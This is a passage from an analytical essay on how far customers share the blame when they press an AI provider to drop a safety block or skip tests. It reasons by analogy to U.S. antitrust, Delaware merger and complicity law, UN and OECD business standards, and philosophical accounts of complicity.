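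Read literally, conspiracy law would also make every drug buyer guilty of conspiring to deal in drugs, because a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime and every sale involves an agreement. American federal courts avoid this by holding that a purchase alone, like buying a gram for personal use, doesn't make the buyer a party to the seller's conspiracy. The two must have agreed on something beyond the sale, such as reselling the drugs. A customer who regularly takes large amounts on credit and pays the dealer back out of his own sales may well have made such an agreement, because each now depends on the other's business.

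Other countries are sometimes less lenient. *Is a buyer party to the sale?*, a 2009 post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, mentions a Canadian decision that a buyer who encourages the seller abets the sale, and an Australian decision under which a person can be liable for supplying a drug to himself.

### Which of the reasons apply outside court?

There are several reasons for these results, and some have little to do with blame. Justice Souter's point about the word "sale" helps settle what a statute means, but it doesn't show how much blame a customer deserves.

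The exemption for inevitable participants wouldn't help the four buyers described earlier much either. A provider can drop a block without anyone asking and without losing a single customer, so neither the letters from A and C nor the departures of B and the D firms were an inevitable part of what it did. If B and the D firms deserve less blame than A, it must be for another reason.

Courts also have to respect a legislature's decision to punish buyers less, but no legislature has made such a decision about customers who press an AI provider to drop a voluntary block. The reasons for leniency could still apply to these customers, but the reasons for leniency toward drug buyers mostly don't. Kneedler and colleagues attributed the lighter penalty for a first possession offence to a hope that the person's first involvement with drugs would be his last. A drug user mainly endangers himself, whereas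 the block in the example protects other people. Congress has been less lenient about drugs that endanger others. Even a first offender can get three years in prison for possessing flunitrazepam, which rapists use to incapacitate their victims.

Abuelhawa had also broken the law by buying the cocaine. The Court spared him six felonies, but it didn't suggest his purchases were innocent.

Fairness to minor participants is a moral reason, and it applies well to these firms too. If customers were accessories, a man who bought one gram for himself would have the same kind of conviction as the dealer who lived off such sales. But this reason depends on how small a person's part was, and asking can be a small part just as buying can. It helps C, with its $3,000 and its probably useless letter, about as much as it helps any single D firm. It does little for B, which took away $6 million.

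Purpose separates buyers from askers more clearly. In *Rewis v. United States* (1971), which Kneedler and colleagues discuss, the Supreme Court considered a law against crossing state lines with intent to promote or facilitate an illegal gambling business. It held that a gambler who crossed a state line to place bets wasn't guilty, because wanting to be a customer isn't the same as wanting to promote the business.

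We can test whether a customer has the relevant purpose by asking whether it would have failed in its aim if the provider had kept the block. A and C would have failed, because they wrote to get the block dropped. B would not have, since it already has what it wanted from the rival and may never hear what the provider decided. The same is true of a D firm. But a firm that left in order to make the provider drop the block would have failed, so a customer can have the purpose without writing a letter.

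Lack of purpose isn't a complete defence, at least morally. B knows that its departure gives the provider a reason to do something dangerous. If a farmer diverts a stream to water his own field, knowing that it will flood the cottage below, having nothing against the people who live there isn't much of an excuse. B's excuse is better than the farmer's because the provider can still refuse to drop the block, whereas the flood doesn't depend on anyone else's decision.

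### When buying is itself the offence

Legislatures do sometimes punish people merely for acquiring something, partly to shrink the market for it. Receiving stolen goods is an old example. If nobody bought stolen bicycles, thieves would have little reason to steal more than they could use themselves. Under the Model Penal Code, the buyer is guilty if he knows the goods are stolen or believes they probably are, unless he means to return them to the owner. In England the maximum sentence for handling stolen goods is fourteen years, twice the maximum for theft. The higher maximum makes some sense for a professional receiver, who may keep a dozen thieves in business.

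The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about images of child sexual abuse in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Ohio had prosecuted Clyde Osborne for keeping such photographs at home. In 1969 the Court had held that a state may not punish people merely for having obscene material in their own homes, since it has no business controlling what they think. It treated Ohio's law differently because the law was meant to protect children. It reasoned that punishing possession would reduce demand, and therefore production. Much of the trade had also gone underground, so the state could not easily stop it by pursuing only producers and distributors. The Court added that the images permanently record the abuse and continue to harm the child, and that abusers use them to draw in other children. It upheld the ban but ordered a new trial for Osborne because the jury instructions had left out part of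 the offence.

The prosecution doesn't have to prove in either case that the defendant's purchase led to another theft or another photograph, or treat the buyer as an accessory to the original wrong. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle is guilty of receiving it, not of stealing it, because the theft was over before he got involved. A legislature that wants to shrink a market has a reason to forbid buying even if each buyer deserves only a little blame, so such an offence doesn't show that buyers are as bad as sellers.

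Buyers of stolen goods and of child abuse images are easier to blame than most customers because they generally know what they are getting, and it comes from a wrong done to someone, such as the theft of a bicycle or the abuse of a child. The buyer may be paying the wrongdoer for having done it. Keeping the thing also prolongs the harm, because the bicycle's owner still doesn't have it back.

Other acquisition offences depend on how the buyer got the thing. Kneedler and colleagues point out that American law makes it a felony to obtain a controlled drug by deception. Receiving one from a person under 18 who isn't an immediate family member is also a felony, even if the buyer doesn't know the seller's age. The customer mentioned earlier, who poses as a hospital to get a block lifted, resembles the buyer who obtains a drug by deception.

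### Is buying AI services like buying stolen goods?

An ordinary purchase of AI services has little in common with these offences, because the customer pays for a service that has many harmless uses and that the provider can supply without dropping a safeguard. The order of events also differs. A thief steals the bicycle before selling it, but B and the D firms took their business to the rival before the provider dropped the block, so they weren't paying for the result of that wrong.

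A customer who arrives later and buys the provider's model because the block has gone is more like a buyer of stolen goods. If the customer knows whom the block protected, it is rewarding the provider for dropping it, and other providers may well notice. The comparison still isn't exact. Dropping the block exposes third parties to a risk of misuse, but a customer who uses the model carefully needn't add to that misuse, whereas even a careful rider of a stolen bicycle keeps it from its owner.

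Governments also have less need to pursue an AI provider's customers. Ohio had trouble finding the people who made the images, but a large AI provider is easy to find, and a government that thinks a block is essential can require the provider to keep it. If providers began secretly selling models without the block, the case for punishing customers who knowingly bought them would be much more like Ohio's.

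## Which rules single out a buyer who presses for special treatment?

Business customers often press their suppliers, usually over price, and the law mostly encourages this. But some rules deal with buyers whose pressure leads a supplier to wrong someone else. An American competition statute protects small shops from discounts that only the biggest customers can get. Delaware company law protects shareholders whose managers sell the company badly. International human rights standards protect workers whom a supplier may harm in its hurry to fill an order. In each case, as when a buyer asks an AI provider to drop a safeguard, the people harmed have no part in the negotiation.

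### The biggest customer's discount

In the 1930s, large American chain stores could get prices from their suppliers that small independent shops couldn't. Congress responded with the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which forbids a seller to charge customers different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition. A seller can defend a lower price by showing that it only passes on real savings from serving a large customer, or that it matches a competitor's equally low price in good faith.

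The original bill covered only sellers. A late amendment in the Senate added section 2(f), which makes it unlawful for a buyer "knowingly to induce or receive" a price that the Act prohibits. Because of the word "receive", a buyer who never asked for a discount can still break the law by accepting one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Automatic Canteen Co. v. F. T. C.* (1953) settled what the buyer has to know. Automatic Canteen sold sweets through some 230,000 vending machines, and it bought some of those sweets for up to 33 per cent less than other customers paid. Sometimes it told suppliers what price it would accept, without asking whether they could justify it. It pressed hardest when it gave them estimates of what they would save on freight, packaging and sales costs, which they could use to justify a discount. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, argued that the company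 knew other customers paid more, so it had to show that the discounts were lawful.

The Court disagreed. A big customer may cost less to serve, so a lower price isn't necessarily unlawful, and the buyer is liable only if it knows that the seller has no defence. Justice Frankfurter added that a buyer could hardly be expected to work out its suppliers' costs. The FTC's standards seemed to call for studies that might mean timing salesmen and lorry drivers with a stopwatch, and the case involved about eighty suppliers.

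The FTC also argued that a buyer who gets a special price through its own efforts should be held responsible if that price turns out to be unlawful. Frankfurter replied that this would cover anyone who bargains. He did not think limiting the rule to "undue pressure" would help, because courts would then have to decide how much pressure was undue, and because the statute also covers buyers who merely receive a low price.

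Pressing a supplier bears on what the buyer knew, even though it isn't itself the offence. According to a congressional report on a neighbouring part of the Act, the word "knowingly" spares businesses that get a special price in the routine course of trade, without soliciting or negotiating it, since nobody can fairly assume they knew it was special. The Court thought the two provisions too different for this to settle the meaning of section 2(f), but the reasoning is sensible. A shopkeeper who finds a low price on an invoice may suppose that everyone pays it, but one who spent a week negotiating for special terms can't plausibly claim ignorance.

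The seller can also give the buyer the missing knowledge. One congressman told the House that section 2(f) would help manufacturers resist their largest customers. A manufacturer could tell a customer that the discount it wanted was bigger than cost savings justified, and the customer would then be equally liable if it insisted. An AI provider that explains whom a block protects puts its customer in much the same position.

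Frankfurter noticed that a seller who warns that a discount is unlawful may only be trying to keep its price up, and it isn't obvious that the buyer has to believe the warning. AI providers have a similar temptation, because calling a crude filter essential is easier than improving it. A customer who has heard that every filter is essential may reasonably want to know more about a particular one, which is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation before asking it to remove the filter.

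### A&P's milk

The U.S. Supreme Court gave buyers more protection in *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. FTC* (1979). The supermarket chain A&P asked Borden, its usual dairy, for an offer to supply more than 200 Chicago-area stores with milk under A&P's own label. Borden proposed terms that it said would save A&P $410,000 a year. A&P then got a bid from a rival dairy, Bowman, that would have saved it about $737,000.

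A&P's buyer called the dairy Borden and said, "I have a bid in my pocket." He told Borden that it was "not even in the ball park" and that improving its offer by $50,000 wouldn't be nearly enough, but he refused to give any details. Borden had just spent more than $5 million on a new plant in Illinois, which it couldn't fully use without A&P's orders. It made a new offer worth $820,000 a year, and A&P accepted, knowing that Borden had gone well below the price bid by its rival, Bowman.

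The FTC found that A&P had broken section 2(f), but the Supreme Court reversed it. Borden had a defence because it reasonably believed that it had to go that low to match a rival, so its price was lawful. A&P therefore hadn't induced or received an unlawful price, whatever it knew about Bowman's bid. Under this strict form of derivative fault, the buyer escapes liability whenever the seller does. The Court also feared that if buyers had to tell a dairy that its bid had already beaten its rivals' bids, dairies would learn each other's prices and compete less.

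Justice Marshall thought this went too far. If a buyer lied about a rival's bid, the seller's honest belief in the lie would protect the buyer. He would have asked separately whether the buyer had acted in good faith. The majority replied that A&P hadn't obtained the offer by lying, and left open what should happen to a buyer who did. The customer who posed as a hospital shows why Marshall's approach is the better guide to blame.

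A customer might also truthfully tell an AI provider that a rival offers a similar model without the block, and the provider may then feel much as Borden did. But the law lets sellers match a rival's price to encourage price competition, and cheaper milk benefits the people who drink it. If a provider drops a block to match a rival, the risk falls on third parties who get nothing in return. So neither the provider nor its customer can rely on Borden's defence.

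Even under these rulings, buyers can still be liable under section 2(f). The FTC ruled that the owner of the Fred Meyer supermarket chain and two of its officers had unlawfully induced suppliers to give the chain better terms, in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1968. But some critics think the courts have made such cases too hard to bring. *The Robinson Patman Act as a Fair Competition Measure* (2023), published by the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the Supreme Court departed from the Act's text and purpose when it limited buyers' liability.

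### Buying a company from people who want to leave

When the directors and senior managers of a Delaware company sell it for cash, they must try to get the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. The bidder wants to pay as little as possible, and sometimes gets a bargain because the managers have their own reasons to sell quickly or to a favourite. The shareholders may then sue the bidder as well as the managers. To win against the bidder, they must prove that the managers owed them a duty and breached it, that the bidder knowingly participated in the breach, and that the breach caused them a loss.

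The Delaware Supreme Court considered such a claim in *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation* (2024). Mindbody sold software to gyms and beauty salons. Its chief executive, Stollmeyer, needed cash and was very impressed by Vista, an investment firm that had shown him how rich the chief executives of its other companies had become. He told Vista about the coming sale of Mindbody nine days before any other bidder heard of it. Vista bought the company for $36.50 a share. The documents that shareholders received before voting on the sale left out this tip-off, although Vista had agreed in the merger contract to review them and correct any omissions.

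The trial judge held Vista liable for failing to correct the documents. The Supreme Court agreed that Stollmeyer had breached his duties, but it reversed the judgment against Vista. To be liable, a bidder must know that the manager's conduct is a breach and that its own conduct is legally improper, and it must take an active part. Vista had at most "passive awareness" of what the shareholders weren't told, and its contract with Mindbody didn't make its silence count as participation.

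TransCanada, a Canadian energy company, behaved more aggressively in the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Columbia Pipeline Group, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2025). The chief executive and the finance chief of Columbia, an American pipeline company, wanted to retire, and each would collect millions of dollars more if somebody bought the company first. TransCanada's negotiator, a former investment banker, had known the finance chief since 1999 and got much useful information from him. A written agreement between the companies barred TransCanada from approaching Columbia without an invitation from Columbia's board. TransCanada kept talking to the finance chief anyway, though the lawyers on both sides seem to have thought this was allowed.

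TransCanada offered $26 a share, then cut its offer to $25.50. It said that if Columbia refused, it would announce within days that the talks were over. Columbia's board accepted. TransCanada's bankers had estimated that each share was worth about $28.45 to the company, including the savings from combining the two businesses.

The trial judge ordered TransCanada to pay about $199 million. He reasoned that such an experienced negotiator should have realised that the Columbia executives were putting their retirement first. The Supreme Court reversed this too, because it required actual knowledge rather than constructive knowledge, which is what a careful person would have realised. The executives' eagerness was ambiguous to TransCanada, particularly as they had turned down several offers above the market price.

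The court also described what a bidder would have to do to participate in a breach. A bidder may bargain aggressively and take advantage of the other side's inexperience. It may not collude with the other side's negotiators, create a conflict of interest for them, or encourage or substantially help them to disregard their duties. A bidder that bribed the directors with a side deal would clearly be participating in the breach.

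This gives bidders a lot of freedom. Wechkin notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Continues to Narrow Aiding and Abetting Liability for Acquirers* that the court had reversed two such damages awards in six months. The parties in each case could cite no other Delaware decision that held a bidder liable for helping the seller's managers breach their duties.

It makes sense to protect bidders, because they can't see inside the other company, they owe it to their own shareholders to pay as little as they can, and fewer of them would bid if every bargain led to a lawsuit. An AI customer can't see inside the provider either. But a bidder who asks for a low price isn't asking the directors to do anything wrong. The directors can refuse, look for a better offer, or accept because they honestly think the price is fair. When A asks a provider to drop a block that it ought to keep, the provider can't agree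 without doing wrong. A is therefore more like a bidder who tells the directors to ignore their shareholders than like TransCanada asking for fifty cents off. If A had only haggled over the model's price, that would have been ordinary bargaining, even if it left the provider with less to spend on safety.

Delaware's test of knowledge seems too lenient as a test of blame. English civil courts, as in the case about the polo club's trade marks, ask whether an accessory knew the facts that made the act wrongful. Delaware courts also ask whether the bidder knew that its own behaviour was improper. A customer might know that a block keeps people from getting hurt and ask the provider to remove it without wondering whether the request was wrong. The customer would lack the knowledge Delaware requires, but most of us would still blame it for not having wondered.

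### Changing an order at the last minute

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which aren't binding law but describe what companies should do about harm to people's rights. They distinguish three ways a company can be connected with such harm. It can cause the harm itself, as a factory does if it makes its staff work with dangerous chemicals without gloves. It can contribute to harm that somebody else causes. Or the harm can be directly linked to its business through a supplier or other partner, although the company did nothing to bring it about.

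The UN human rights office's guide to these principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), describes a clothing retailer whose supplier, in breach of its contract, passes embroidery on to children working at home. The harm is directly linked to the retailer's clothes, but the retailer hasn't contributed to it. In another of the guide's examples, a company contributes to harm by changing its product requirements at the last minute without adjusting the deadline or the price, which pushes its supplier to breach labour standards in order to deliver.

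Suppose a shop has ordered ten thousand shirts for Friday, and on Tuesday it asks for a different collar without moving the deadline. The shop doesn't ask anyone to sew all night, and its manager might be upset to hear that they had. But the shop created a problem that the factory could hardly solve any other way. The fruit grower who insisted on delivery by six, whatever it took, did something similar, though unlike the shop he was thinking about the driver.

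The classification affects what the company should do next. A company that has contributed to the harm should stop doing so and help put it right. One that is only directly linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has to get the supplier to change, but it doesn't necessarily have to compensate anyone. A large customer usually has more influence than a small one, so it has more to do even if it wasn't at fault.

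The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the same categories in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018). Under the guidance, a company contributes to harm if it causes someone else to do it, makes it easier for them, or gives them an incentive. The contribution must be substantial, not minor or trivial. Companies should consider how far they encouraged the harm, how foreseeable it was, and whether they did anything to make it less likely.

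A company can therefore contribute to harm that it should have foreseen but didn't, which is the kind of knowledge that Delaware found insufficient. The difference is easier to accept given the consequences. It seems fair to expect a retailer to notice what its deadlines do to a factory and to change them, but ordering it to pay $199 million for failing to notice would be much harsher.

Pressing an AI provider for an early release can work like the late change of collar. A bank might arrange to start using a new model on 1 June to answer customers' questions, then decide in mid-May that the model should also be able to move money between accounts. This change calls for new tests that would take six weeks, but the bank insists on the original date. The bank has made it impossible to finish the tests in time, though it hasn't asked the provider to skip them.

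A clothing factory may depend on a handful of retailers and fear losing any of them, while a large AI provider can often tell a bank to wait. The retailer also knows roughly how long it takes to sew a shirt, whereas the bank may not know how long a safety test takes until the provider tells it, so the harm is less foreseeable at first. Once the provider has said the test takes six weeks, the bank is in the same position as the retailer and can also move the date.

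A simple request for an earlier release is easier to defend, because the provider may have finished its tests and be waiting for its marketing department. A bank that writes "we'd love to have it in May, if you've finished testing by then" is asking the provider to hurry but gives it no reason to drop a test.

### Applying the rules to the four buyers

The table lists what a buyer must have done to fall under each rule. For the UN and OECD standards, it covers only contributing to harm, because a company can be directly linked to harm without being at fault.

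| Rule | Request | Knowledge | Breach by the other side | Substantial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson-Patman Act, section 2(f) | Not needed, since receiving is enough | The buyer knows that the seller has no defence for the price | The seller's price must be unlawful | The price difference must threaten competition |
| Delaware law on bidders | Not needed, but the bidder must take an active part, for instance by encouraging the breach | Actual knowledge of the breach and of the bidder's own impropriety | A manager or director must breach a duty to shareholders | Substantial assistance to a breach that causes a loss |
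| UN and OECD standards, contributing | Not needed | It can be enough that the company should have foreseen the harm | Another party must harm people's rights, legally or not | More than a minor or trivial contribution |

None of the rules requires a request, but a request can help satisfy the conditions they do set. It may show what the buyer knew, amount to encouragement, or give the provider a reason to act.

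Section 2(f) concerns prices and the Delaware rule concerns duties to shareholders, so they apply to AI safeguards only by analogy. Suppose that the provider wrongly drops the block for everyone, and that all four kinds of buyer knew whom the block protected.

Under a rule like section 2(f), A and C would both be liable. They asked for the change, knew that the provider had no good excuse for making it, and now benefit from it. C would be liable even if nobody had read its letter, because it would still have knowingly received the benefit. But so would every well-informed customer who stayed with the provider, including those who had wanted to keep the block. The word "receive" suits a discount, which a buyer can turn down, better than a change that the provider makes for everyone. B and the D firms have left, so they receive nothing from the provider.

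The Delaware rule separates A from B most clearly. A encouraged the provider to do the wrong itself, and with $6 million behind it the encouragement could well be substantial. If A also knew that it shouldn't have asked, it meets the test. B and each D firm looked after their own interests and took their business elsewhere, as a bidder may when it doesn't like the terms. C did encourage the provider, but the Delaware judges borrow from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard American summary of the law of civil wrongs, under which a person's part may be too slight to make them liable. C's part, a letter from a $3,000 customer, was probably too slight.

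A also contributes under the OECD's definition, and C's part is again probably trivial. B is harder to classify. By withdrawing $6 million over the block, B gave the provider a strong incentive to drop it, and could foresee that the provider might do so. The definition doesn't require B to have asked. But the guidance is mostly about how companies treat the suppliers they deal with, and it would be odd to say that B had to keep buying from a provider it no longer wanted to use. If B did contribute, it was because its account was so large. A single D firm's account is too small to count, although the 2,000 firms together withdrew the same amount as B.

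## Is asking worse than buying when everything else is equal?

Buyers A and B each spend $6 million a year, and both know that the block protects other people. A asks the provider to drop it, while B silently moves to a less restrictive rival. Most people would probably think A is worse, but A differs from B in two ways. A made a request, and A wants the provider to drop the block, whereas B only knows that the provider might. To tell which difference matters, we need two more buyers who spend the same amount and know the same things.

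Buyer E could tolerate the block. It switches to the rival without telling the provider, hoping the lost revenue will make the provider drop the block, and plans to come back if it does. Buyer F sends the provider the same letter as A, but only because its clients keep complaining and it wants to show them it tried. F would be relieved if the provider refused.

| | Wants the provider to drop the block | Has no such aim, but knows it may happen |
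|---|---|---|
| Asks | A | F |
| Leaves silently | E | B |

There are at least four arguments that asking is worse than buying. We can test them on these buyers and on two awkward cases, one where the provider ignores the letter and one where it had decided to drop the block before the letter came.

### Wanting the block gone

The simplest argument that A is worse than B is about intention. A is trying to bring about a wrong, while B gets what it wants from the rival whether or not the wrong happens. Aiming at a wrong is worse than foreseeing one as a side effect.

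Kadish's *Reckless Complicity* (1997) gives an example of the difference. A bedridden employee wants some records from his employer's safe, so he tells the combination to someone he knows is a career burglar and sends him to fetch them. He realises the burglar may well go back for the money, and one day the burglar does. The employee took a bad risk with other people's property but didn't intend to take part in a burglary, so Kadish thinks he is less culpable than the burglar.

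B resembles the employee, but the example defends B less well than it might seem to. Burglary requires an intention to steal, which the employee lacked. Kadish argues that if the main offender's crime is only one of recklessness, a reckless helper can have the same kind of fault. Our provider is probably reckless. It doesn't want anyone to get hurt, but it knowingly exposes people to danger to win back customers. B also knowingly adds to that danger, to get a more convenient model.

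Kadish doesn't recommend that courts convict people on this basis. A common worry is that people would then have to go about their ordinary business fretting over what somebody else might do as a result. B could fairly raise the same worry. To avoid putting pressure on the provider, B would have to keep paying for a product that doesn't suit it, while A only has to refrain from writing a letter. Gardner makes a similar point about complicity in general. He thinks we should care about other people's wrongs as well as our own, but that preventing somebody else's wrong is usually more burdensome than not prompting it.

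This difference in cost seems to be a good reason to blame B less, but not E, which could tolerate the block and left only to get rid of it.

A's intention is the same whether the provider acts on the letter, ignores it or had already made up its mind. E has the same intention but asked for nothing, while F asked without having that intention. So the argument from intention shows that A is worse than B, but not that the request is what makes A worse.

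### Giving the provider a reason

If A broke into the provider's offices and switched off the block, A would be the one doing wrong. A letter requesting that the provider switch it off works only if someone there reads it and decides to do so.

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré treated this difference as important in *Causation in the Law*. They held that someone who prompts a crime causes it only if he uses threats, lies or authority. Otherwise the offender's free choice comes between the prompting and the crime. Kadish used the same idea in a 1985 article to explain why the law has a separate doctrine of complicity. The ordinary rules about causing harm don't deal well with harm that results from another person's voluntary act, so the law needs another way to hold liable those who prompted it or helped.

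This suggests a second argument against A. The provider's decision is its own, so a customer can share in it only by influencing the provider's reasons. By asking, A gives the provider a reason to drop the block. B merely shops elsewhere and offers the provider nothing, so only A shares in the decision.

But losing $6 million is also a reason for the provider to drop the block, and probably a better one than a letter. The provider's finance director will consider the loss even though B never presented it as an argument.

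Gardner's account of causation makes it even harder to let B off here. He accepts that one person's act can lead to another person's free act. If I pay a hitman to kill an enemy, the killing is a consequence of my payment, even though only he is the killer. The principal and the accomplice both make a difference, but the accomplice does so through the principal. B can do that as easily as A can. Gardner adds that contributing to a wrong gives a person something to justify, and we may need to hear the justification before we call them an accomplice. B has a reasonable justification, since it needed a model it could use, while E's is much worse.

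Suppose the provider ignores A's letter. On Gardner's view, A is then not an accomplice, just as someone who tries and fails to kill is not a murderer. Mellema (2011), in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, thinks that someone who tries to help with a wrong, intending it to succeed, may be morally complicit even if the effort has no effect. Gardner and Mellema therefore disagree about whether A shares in the provider's wrong if the provider later drops the block for some other reason. Both can still hold that A did something wrong.

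In *Incitement*, Carr (2021) describes a speaker who urges a crowd to commit a crime. In one version, the police suddenly arrive and stop the crowd. In another, the crowd commits the crime, but it was already so angry that the feeble speech made no difference. The speaker seems to have acted wrongly both times, and Carr concludes that we can't explain what is wrong with incitement by its effects alone.

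The second version resembles the case of the provider that has already decided. As in law, A's letter may still count if it strengthens the managers' resolve. A might object that the managers would have gone ahead without it, or that another customer would have written instead.

Gardner compares this kind of excuse with that of an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer may be right, but he still has to justify his own sales. He could cite the sales he prevented only if he had gone into the business to prevent them, and he obviously hadn't. Similarly, a customer might hear that a larger customer is about to demand the removal of the whole block, and ask for a narrow exception in the hope that it will satisfy everybody. That customer can point to the worse outcome it was trying to prevent, but A can't, because A only wanted the block gone.

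E is again the hardest case for anyone who thinks the request matters. It never contacted the provider, but that doesn't rule out complicity. Mellema describes an American case in which two brothers planned to murder a man, and somebody arranged to warn him by telegraph. A man named Tally persuaded the telegraph operator not to send the warning, and the brothers killed their victim. They didn't know what Tally had done, but the court still held that he was complicit. Like Tally, E worked towards somebody else's wrong without telling them, and its lost custom may influence the provider more than A's letter does.

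### Answering for somebody else's decision

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) argues that if A influenced the provider, it can be perfectly fair to blame A for what the provider then did, even though the provider chose freely. He uses two stories with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*.

In the first, Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He finds Mouzone, aims a gun and pulls the trigger, knowing he has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. Mouzone dies.

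In the second story, Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone once murdered the lover of a robber named Omar. Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells him the truth, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist the urge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so, as Stringer wanted. Blomberg says that no legal system he knows of would convict Stringer in this story.

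Blomberg thinks Stringer is just as much to blame for the killing in both. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A person directly controls only his own decisions and movements. In Lone Killer, Stringer moves a finger, and the rest depends on the gun, the bullet and whether anything gets in the way.
2. We still blame him for the killing, because he acted freely and wrongly, he intended and foresaw the death, and it came about in roughly the way he expected.
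3. All of that is also true in Testimony, where he moves his tongue and lips.
4. So he is as blameworthy for the killing in Testimony as in Lone Killer.

Some philosophers object that a person can't have enough control over a result that depends on someone else's choices. Unlike a bullet, Omar has a mind of his own, and a police car outside Mouzone's house might have been enough to deter him. Blomberg replies that a chain of events can be fragile and still be predictable. If Stringer knows Omar well enough to predict what he will do, it doesn't matter that Omar would have behaved differently if a few things had changed.

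The argument also relies on Blomberg's explicit but contested assumption that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. If a bird flew in front of Stringer's bullet, for example, he wouldn't be to blame for a death. People who reject this kind of luck would blame him only for what he controlled. They would blame A equally whether the provider granted its request or ignored it.

Blomberg would treat the two outcomes differently. If Omar hangs up before Stringer can tell him anything, Stringer has no killing to answer for. If Omar had already heard the truth that morning and was on his way to Mouzone's house, Stringer's call would have changed nothing, and Omar alone would be responsible for the killing. Stringer would still be to blame for making the call. The same goes for A if the provider ignores its letter or has already settled the matter.

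If A's letter works, Blomberg's argument makes A responsible for the dropping of the block, provided that A could see that the letter was likely to work. A intends the provider to drop the block but, unlike Stringer, who wanted a man dead, doesn't intend anyone to get hurt. A is at most reckless about the injuries, while B is at most reckless about both the injuries and the dropping of the block. Blomberg thinks that people can be responsible for wrongs they recklessly bring about through others, though they are less blameworthy than if they had intended them.

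Stringer gives Omar testimony but never asks him to kill anyone. He changes what Omar knows and expects him to kill as a result, much as E changes the provider's revenue. If Blomberg is right about Stringer, E is as responsible for the provider's decision as A is, as long as each could expect to succeed.

### Why the provider's blame doesn't reduce the buyer's

A might accept all this and still say that the provider should take most of the blame because it made the decision. This assumes that each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame, so if one person takes more, less remains for everyone else. Blomberg calls this the "pie model" and rejects it, as many other philosophers have.

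Blame isn't divided among wrongdoers the way compensation can be. If a court awards an injured person £100,000 and orders the provider to pay £70,000, only £30,000 remains for someone else to pay. But if two lifeguards both skip their shift to watch a football match and a child drowns, neither's blame is halved by the other's absence, because each knew that the pool needed watching and went anyway.

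Blomberg proposes that we blame each person for the bad will they showed in the wrong. In one of his variations, Omar kills Mouzone in an especially brutal way that Stringer had no reason to expect. Only Omar is to blame for the brutality. Their blame for the killing can therefore differ, but only because of what each intended and knew, not because they had to divide it between them.

If a provider drops the block at A's request and both know the danger, the provider deserves blame because it could have refused, and A deserves blame for asking. If A had also threatened to ruin the provider, the provider might deserve less blame because refusing would have been harder. A would deserve more blame for making the threat, not because the provider's share had passed to it.

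The same reasoning stops buyers from using each other as an excuse. B can't say that it did nothing wrong because A was worse.

### Leading somebody into wrong

The fourth argument is that persuading someone to do wrong is bad for them as well as for the victim, because it makes them guilty. Blomberg suggests that in Testimony, Stringer may also be to blame for corrupting Omar.

In *The Ethics of Co-operation in Wrongdoing*, the philosopher David Oderberg distinguishes two ways of being involved in another person's wrong. Soliciting a wrong means only leading the other person into it, by a request, an appeal or an invitation, while co-operating means only helping to carry it out. Oderberg also describes a stronger kind of leading, seduction, which includes commands and enticement through praise.

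A is plainly soliciting. B is harder to classify, because it neither invites the provider to drop the block nor helps it do so. So the argument is that A, unlike B, commits an extra wrong against the provider by leading it to do wrong.

B tempts the provider, but tempting someone isn't always a way of leading them. Someone who forgets a wallet on a park bench may tempt a passer-by without inviting anyone to steal it. But someone who leaves a wallet on a colleague's desk, hoping she will take it and lose her job, has tried to corrupt her without saying a word. E is more like this second person, because it created the temptation in order to have the provider give in.

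A provider is also less clearly corruptible than Omar. A large company with its own lawyers and safety staff is hardly an innocent that A has led astray. The argument works better for the individuals involved. A junior account manager who has never had to refuse a customer this big may spend weeks arguing A's case against the safety staff and come to believe that their worries are exaggerated. A has then had a bad influence on her, whatever its effect on the company. But losing B's account might affect her in much the same way, and B's managers could probably foresee that.

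If the provider ignores the letter, A has corrupted nobody, though it has tried to. If the provider had already decided to drop the safeguard, Oderberg would call the letter scandal, in an older sense of the word, rather than solicitation. A doesn't lead the provider into wrongdoing, but its letter implies approval, which may strengthen the provider's intention or set a bad example to others. A customer that posts its request on a public forum might set a bad example even if the provider never reads the post, because other customers may conclude that respectable firms see nothing wrong with asking.

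This approval is one thing that A adds and E doesn't. Similarly, Carr notes that people who incite a crowd often supply a rationale that makes the crime look justified, along with a kind of permission to commit it. In the letter, A might argue that the block is childish and that serious companies don't need it. A manager at the provider who already wants the revenue could then give her colleagues that argument as a respectable reason to drop the block. When E leaves silently, the manager sees the lost business but gets no assurance that dropping the block is acceptable.

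### Is a request only evidence?

In three of the four arguments, E was about as blameworthy as A. In the fourth, the request added only approval. A sceptic could conclude that asking adds no blame of its own. On this view, a request matters because it usually shows that the buyer wanted the block gone and tried to influence the provider. If we already know both from another source, whether the buyer asked doesn't affect the blame.

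Moore's *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability* gives this view some support. Lawyers usually treat being an accomplice as a separate basis for guilt, alongside committing a crime, attempting one and answering for the acts of one's associates. Moore thinks the separate category is largely unnecessary because we can judge accomplices as we judge anybody else, by whether they caused the harm, only raised the chance of it, or intended it without contributing anything.

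Moore writes about accomplices, not customers, but his approach extends easily to customers. A and E both intended the provider to drop the block, and both made this more likely. On Moore's approach, calling A a solicitor and E a mere buyer would not further help us judge how much blame they deserve.

Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, replies that causal contributions differ in kind, while Moore thinks they differ only in size. People act for reasons, so they can contribute to events in ways that planets and enzymes can't. An accomplice contributes through what the principal does, so the accomplice's wrong can be different from the principal's even if both lead to the same harm. Gardner also thinks a person can sometimes commit both wrongs at once. Duff (2007) argues instead that even if Moore is right about what accomplices do, their intentions and foresight still leave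 room for a separate kind of liability.

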